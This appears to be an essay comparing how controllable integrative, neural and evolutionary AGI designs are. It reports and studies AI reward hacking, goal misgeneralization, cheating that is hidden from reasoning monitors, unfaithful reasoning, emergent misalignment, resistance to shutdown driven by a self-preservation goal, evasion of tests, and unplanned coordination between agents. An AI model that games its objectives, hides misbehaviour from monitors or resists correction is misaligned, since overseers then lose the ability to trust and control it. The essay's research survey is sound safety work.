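In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel suggested eight goals for an advanced OpenCog system: joy, growth, choice, continuity, novelty, human fulfilment, human satisfaction with the system, and self-preservation. Several are extremely broad. Joy, for example, means the pleasure of sentient beings across the whole universe. Growth means the creation of new patterns and continuity means the persistence of old ones, so their relative weights would determine how conservative the system was. Goertzel calls the list a somewhat arbitrary first attempt.

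He would state most of the goals in ordinary language, because human values are as ambiguous as the words for them. He would also tell the system to treat the wording as a pointer to ideas in human culture and not to obsess over it. This avoids the rigidity of a formula, but programmers then set only the words, and the system learns how to interpret them.

Even a precise formula for a goal wouldn't settle what the system pursues. Goertzel's example is novelty, which a programmer could define mathematically. If the exact formula takes too much computing, the system will develop rough approximations for particular situations and pursue those as subgoals. A bad approximation could lead it to register novelty where there is none, and to judge that improving the approximation would bring nothing new. Reserving a fixed amount of effort for improvements doesn't remove the problem, because the existing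 subgoals influence how the system spends that effort.

Something similar happened in a much simpler system in 2018, when Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching situations they couldn't predict, a common stand-in for novelty. When the researchers put a television in a maze and let an agent change the channel, the agent explored the maze far less effectively because each new picture was random and therefore unpredictable.

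Two of Goertzel's eight goals could also make a system harder to correct or stop. The goal of self-preservation gives it a reason to resist being switched off, and the goal of making people "appear to be" pleased with it gives it a reason to hide its mistakes. The other goals might outweigh these reasons, but only if the designers weighted the goals correctly.

Goertzel has also taken different positions on whether the goals should stay fixed. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) recommends stable goals arranged in a hierarchy. In the IEET essay, Goertzel is open to letting the system change even its top-level goals. He compares fixed goals to the human drives for sex and status, which evolved and which people now work around with inventions such as birth control. A mind stuck with goals written by much less intelligent beings might develop similar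 workarounds. Either choice gives up some control, because fixing the goals preserves any mistakes in them, while a system free to revise them may not move in a direction that people would choose.

### Could it be more ethical than a person?

In 2012, Goertzel claimed that an AGI that had goals based on commonsense ethics and reasoned rigorously about how to achieve them should reliably behave much more ethically than any human being. His main reason was that CogPrime would consistently choose the actions most likely, given its knowledge, to achieve its goals, whereas people have conflicting motives. He also wanted compassionate people to educate it in a virtual or physical school, where he expected it to develop its own variant of human ethics.

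The IEET essay gives a better idea of how that variant might differ. People tend to believe what suits their goals, and a system built on probability should do this much less. People also care far more about a starving child in front of them than about one far away, and Goertzel doesn't expect a reasonably consistent system to share this preference. Where modern values conflict with older, more tribal ones, he expects the system mostly to adopt the modern ones, partly because it could observe them more easily in people's behaviour. He acknowledges that the result closely matches his own values and that people who prefer the older ones would like it less, so whether such a system is "more ethical" than a person depends partly on who is judging.

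Consistency also helps only if the goals are right. Sympathy or doubt often stops people from acting on a terrible principle, but a perfectly consistent system would act on it. Goertzel's claim assumes a sound goal system, which is the hardest part to build. He said at the time that guaranteeing ethical behaviour seemed infeasible, and that no CogPrime system was advanced enough for a meaningful test of its ethics.

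Goertzel and Pitt explain that a mathematical proof of good behaviour is probably out of reach because it would require major advances in several branches of mathematics, a formal definition of "friendly", and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. They instead propose ways to improve the odds of good behaviour, such as keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and closely involving people in them. They also lean towards open-source development, though they recognise that someone malicious could copy the code. Anyone with a copy could also change the system's goals if the design makes them easy to read and edit.

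### What CogPrime's records leave out

CogPrime's probabilistic logic system, PLN, used stored figures to infer that a block staircase would hold the agent. One of these figures was that 80% of staircases were sturdy. If the staircase collapses, an operator can look up each figure, find the wrong one and change it.

Since most Atoms have no English name, the trail would usually be harder to read than that. A typical record might be that Atom 48,211 implies Atom 90,377 with a strength of 0.8. To find out what either Atom represents, the operator would have to follow its links to other Atoms, most of them also nameless. In OmegaClaw, Goertzel's current agent, the trail also stops at the language model, because the AtomSpace can record what the model contributed but not how the model produced it.

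A more serious problem is that a rule's logic is only part of its meaning. Goertzel says the meaning of a rule linking a context, a procedure and a goal lies largely in the activity ECAN sets off around it. Two copies of CogPrime could store the same rule but act on it differently because their association links differed, and an operator who compared only the rules wouldn't see why.

These links also complicate corrections. In the earlier example, the goal of getting the ball passed on 20 units of importance: 12 to "steps", 6 to "ladder" and 2 to "paint". Suppose an operator deletes the link to "steps" because the agent keeps building staircases that collapse. The 20 units are now split between the other two Atoms in the same 3:1 ratio as before, so "ladder" receives 15 and "paint" receives 5. Removing one bad association has unintentionally more than doubled the importance passed to "paint",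 which is irrelevant.

CogPrime is also supposed to recover from damage. If an agent partly forgets how to build the base of a tower, Goertzel expects it to work this out again from what it knows about building the middle. This is useful after an accidental loss, but the system might also rebuild a dangerous skill that an operator had deliberately deleted.

Cognitive synergy extends this difficulty to the whole system. The more each process relies on the others' intermediate results, the harder it is to change one without affecting the rest.

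Goertzel doesn't expect anyone to predict the whole system in detail from its parts. He may be right that this doesn't prevent people from building a mind, but it makes the mind harder to control. An advanced CogPrime would also modify itself radically. It would use supercompilation, which replaces a procedure with an equivalent one that runs much faster, and would eventually design new algorithms by proving theorems about itself. The faster procedure gives the same results, which is a safeguard, but heavily optimised code is usually harder to read, and a new algorithm need not be equivalent to the old one. After several rounds of these changes, an operator who understood the original CogPrime well might hardly understand the system at all.

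### One objective, easily misstated

Directing a system that maximises a single number can go wrong, though it looks simpler because the designer only has to choose the number. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook gives the example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten pieces of dirt on the floor, and that the designer gives the robot one point for each piece it collects, at one piece per step. If the robot cleans the room and stops, it earns 10 points. To maximise its points over 100 steps, it would instead spend one step emptying its bag onto the floor after each cleaning, then start again. It would complete nine rounds and collect one more piece, earning 91 points and leaving nine pieces on the floor.

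The designer could subtract a point for every piece of dirt the robot drops. The robot might then knock over a plant pot, because the penalty doesn't cover soil that falls from a pot. Each correction closes one loophole, and a more capable robot is better at finding others.

In 2016, OpenAI researchers described an agent trained on the score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers expected the agent to learn to race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

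Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that an ideal reward-maximising agent, like AIXI, would tamper with its own inputs if it could, even with unlimited computing power, because false reward signals count as much as real ones. This resembles the false novelty that worries Goertzel, but in his system the problem would come from poor approximations, while their agent would tamper as a result of calculating correctly.

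Trained networks have a second problem: they can learn the wrong goal even when the objective is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was always for reaching the coin, but going right had earned just as much in training, so nobody could tell from the training scores which goal the network had learned.

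### Reading a trained network

Researchers can now read some of the concepts a network represents, as the work on Claude's J-space showed. But the method used there doesn't reveal how those concepts relate, so it doesn't yet provide anything like PLN's list of premises.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether such tools help people discover a model's goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it by examining the network, testing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately given the model the objective, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

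The reasoning that models write before they answer is much easier to read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one language model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and results. But when the researchers penalised the agent for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Training on the reasoning can therefore make it useless for detecting cheating.

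Written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time. Finding nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem, though a suspicious passage is still good evidence of one.

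In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Monitoring works best when a task is so hard that a model has to write out its intermediate steps, and more capable models may need to write out less. If this continues, the written reasoning, which is the most readable part of these systems, will become less informative as they become more powerful.

Correcting one part of a network is difficult because the same weights serve many purposes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, in some cases saying that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for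 insecure code for a security class.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later linked much of the side effects to identifiable patterns inside the network, and found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse them. Developers can therefore correct a network, but they have to check its behaviour far outside the area they changed.

These difficulties come more from how a network stores knowledge than from its reliance on one algorithm. Pei Wang's NARS is also based on a single principle, but a person could read and edit its stored statements about as easily as the contents of an AtomSpace. NARS's goals are less certain, because a goal it derives as a means to another can become independent of that first goal.

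### Rules without outcomes

The designer of an artificial world chooses its rules, its environment and sometimes its rewards, then has to wait and see what the inhabitants become. Ray didn't put parasites into Tierra, and he couldn't have prevented them without changing the rules for every other organism.

Evolving systems can also adapt to attempts to control them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop copying there, so they passed the test and went back to reproducing quickly.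 None of them understood the test, but Ofria's rule had removed every fast copier except those that behaved differently during it.

Emergentist systems are hard to understand above the lowest level. A researcher can inspect every instruction in Tierra or every number in a cellular automaton without learning which elements are working as a unit. Brooks's robots were an exception, because an engineer could switch off a higher layer and leave the lower ones working, but they had only about a dozen behaviours.

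Predicting what a system will do usually means running it. No general procedure can determine whether a pattern in Conway's Game of Life will eventually die out, because the game can simulate any computer. The same limit applies to programs in general, including CogPrime and language models, so it doesn't make emergentist systems uniquely unpredictable. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular program if they write it with proof in mind, but evolution and self-organisation don't produce programs like that.

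In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had coordinated in ways nobody had planned during a test that was supposed to keep them apart. This matters for any system with many parts, because testers who examine each part alone can't observe what happens when the parts exchange information. CogPrime's processes exchange information constantly, and so do groups of commercial agents.

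### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the main case for dividing intelligence into parts to make it easier to control. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI without building a single general agent. Companies already automate one task at a time, and AI research consists of tasks such as collecting data, designing networks and testing them. If companies automate enough of these tasks, their systems could together develop a new service for almost any purpose. The services would be general as a group, but each would have a limited job, a limited budget and an end point.

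For example, a city that wanted a new railway could use one service to draft several plans and others to find faults and estimate costs, then leave the choice to people. No service would need a lasting goal of its own. People could set each task, read the messages between services and replace any service that performed badly.

Drexler's design is also integrative, but its services are black boxes with clear boundaries. CogPrime's processes are supposed to work inside one another's unfinished searches, which Goertzel considers the most important part of the design. Clear boundaries make services easier to control, but Goertzel thinks they prevent cognitive synergy. If he is right, services will be safer but less intelligent. The loss may be modest, since today's agents get a lot of help from ordinary tools through simple requests and results.

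The standard reply to Drexler is that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking enormous prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly development. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at about 1.2706 times the first, perhaps because that seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. The price rose above $23 million, a level that a $100 book would pass after 52 rounds at that rate.

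An inspector who checked either program separately would have found nothing wrong. The price rose because the product of the two numbers was above 1, and it would have fallen if the product had been below 1. With hundreds of services that learn, nobody would know which numbers to check together.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that general intelligence might first arise in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone, without anyone having decided to build it. The paper proposes controls on how the agents interact, such as monitored markets where they trade services.

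Drexler anticipated part of this problem, arguing that people can prevent harmful cooperation by using services with different training and information and competing tasks, so that they have little basis for colluding. The advice is sensible, but companies often do the opposite, because running many copies of one network is cheaper than training several different ones. Bounded services also make control possible only if their owners keep the boundaries, which they face commercial pressure to remove. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act on their own will outperform those that only advise, since waiting for a person to approve each step is slow.

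### Goertzel and Shapira on stable goals

Limiting each part of a system doesn't settle what happens when the system rewrites itself. Goertzel debated this in 2026 with Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and is much more pessimistic. Both think AI could become vastly more intelligent than people and could kill everyone. They disagree about how likely such an AI is to have goals compatible with human survival, and whether it would keep them.

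Goertzel and Shapira began with the orthogonality thesis, which says that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Goertzel called it dishonest and misleading. He accepted that a brilliant system with terrible goals is probably possible in principle, but said that goals are interwoven with the rest of a mind, so only the likely combinations matter. Shapira separated three claims: that such systems are possible, that they are common among possible systems, and that people will build one. They agreed that the third matters most. Goertzel also conceded that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI with nasty goals would become compassionate as it grew more intelligent.

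Goertzel compared the solution to raising children. He has five, and said that bringing up a child to be warm and compassionate isn't that hard. Shapira objected that it's difficult to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that children have a built-in capacity for it, and said that designers would have to supply the equivalent through the architecture and the initial goals, then work with the system on beneficial projects as it matured. He compared the difficulty to that of building a laptop or a bridge. He considered directing enough money towards human benefit, instead of profit or national security, a separate problem of politics and fundraising. Shapira's objection still has force, because evolution gave children this capacity and nobody has yet shown that a designer can build it into an AI system.

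Shapira also argued that AI systems will get steadily better at achieving their goals, and that this creates conflict because everyone shares one world. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe and doubted that a superintelligence would care about achieving goals or accumulating resources. But he accepted that its measured ability to achieve goals would rise, so much of Shapira's concern still stands, since a system can do great harm to people without seeing them as opponents.

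Goertzel and Shapira came closest to agreeing about self-modification. Goertzel said he had convinced himself mathematically that a sufficiently advanced system with beneficial goals would very probably keep them, because it could simulate the effects of a change to its code and reject any change that would damage those goals. He couldn't show this for a system that had only just reached human level, because such a system couldn't model itself and its surroundings well enough. Shapira agreed that goals would eventually become stable, but he worried that an early version would write a successor with different goals, and that the goals that finally stabilised would be horrible for people.

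A simple calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose each self-modification has a 1% chance of changing a system's goals without anyone noticing. After 100 independent modifications, the chance that the system still has its original goals is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the system gets better at checking, so that the risk halves with each modification, the total risk stays below 2% however many modifications it makes. This is the stability that Goertzel expects. But if the risk starts at 20% and halves each time, the chance of keeping the original goals still falls to about 65%. Almost all of that loss comes from the first few modifications, which are the ones that Shapira worries about and that Goertzel's mathematics doesn't cover.

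Goertzel also considers the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, partly because governments and companies would try to use the first systems for their own ends. He said that researchers would need a formal model of the human world to prove more about that period, and that they don't even have the money to formalise all known mathematics.

Goertzel's own experiments illustrate the early problems on a small scale. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw sometimes completely misinterprets what a user wants, and has occasionally disabled itself by rewriting its own code. His team now has it copy itself and test changes on the copy first. This is a clear improvement and should catch changes that break the agent, but it may miss a change in goals that shows up only later or outside the test, as happened with Ofria's organisms. The team had not yet added the compassionate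 goal system at the time of the debate, so these failures are not evidence about whether that system will work.

### The four tests compared

In theory, a small CogPrime would be the easiest of these systems to control, because people could read its goals and trace its reasoning. That advantage would shrink as it learned concepts that have no names, its components interacted more closely and it rewrote itself. Trained networks are harder to read, but researchers have far more experience finding and correcting their failures. The ratings below are judgements, and those for CogPrime apply mostly to a design that nobody has finished.

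| Test | Integrative: CogPrime | Single-algorithm: trained networks | Emergentist: artificial evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Explicit goals, but the system pursues its own approximations of them | One objective, easy to misstate, and the network may learn a different goal | Only indirectly, through rules and rewards |
| Read the state | Traceable reasoning, but mostly unnamed Atoms whose meaning depends on ECAN | Partly, through interpretability and written reasoning, which is becoming less informative | Every element is visible, but larger structures are hard to identify |
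| Correct one part | Fairly easy at first, harder as the synergy improves | Possible, but narrow changes can have broad effects | Hard, because the population adapts to the correction |
| Predict the whole | Untested, and self-modification would make it harder | Partly, through extensive testing | Usually only by running it |
| Quality of the evidence | Design documents and small prototypes | Many experiments on capable systems | Experiments on simple systems |
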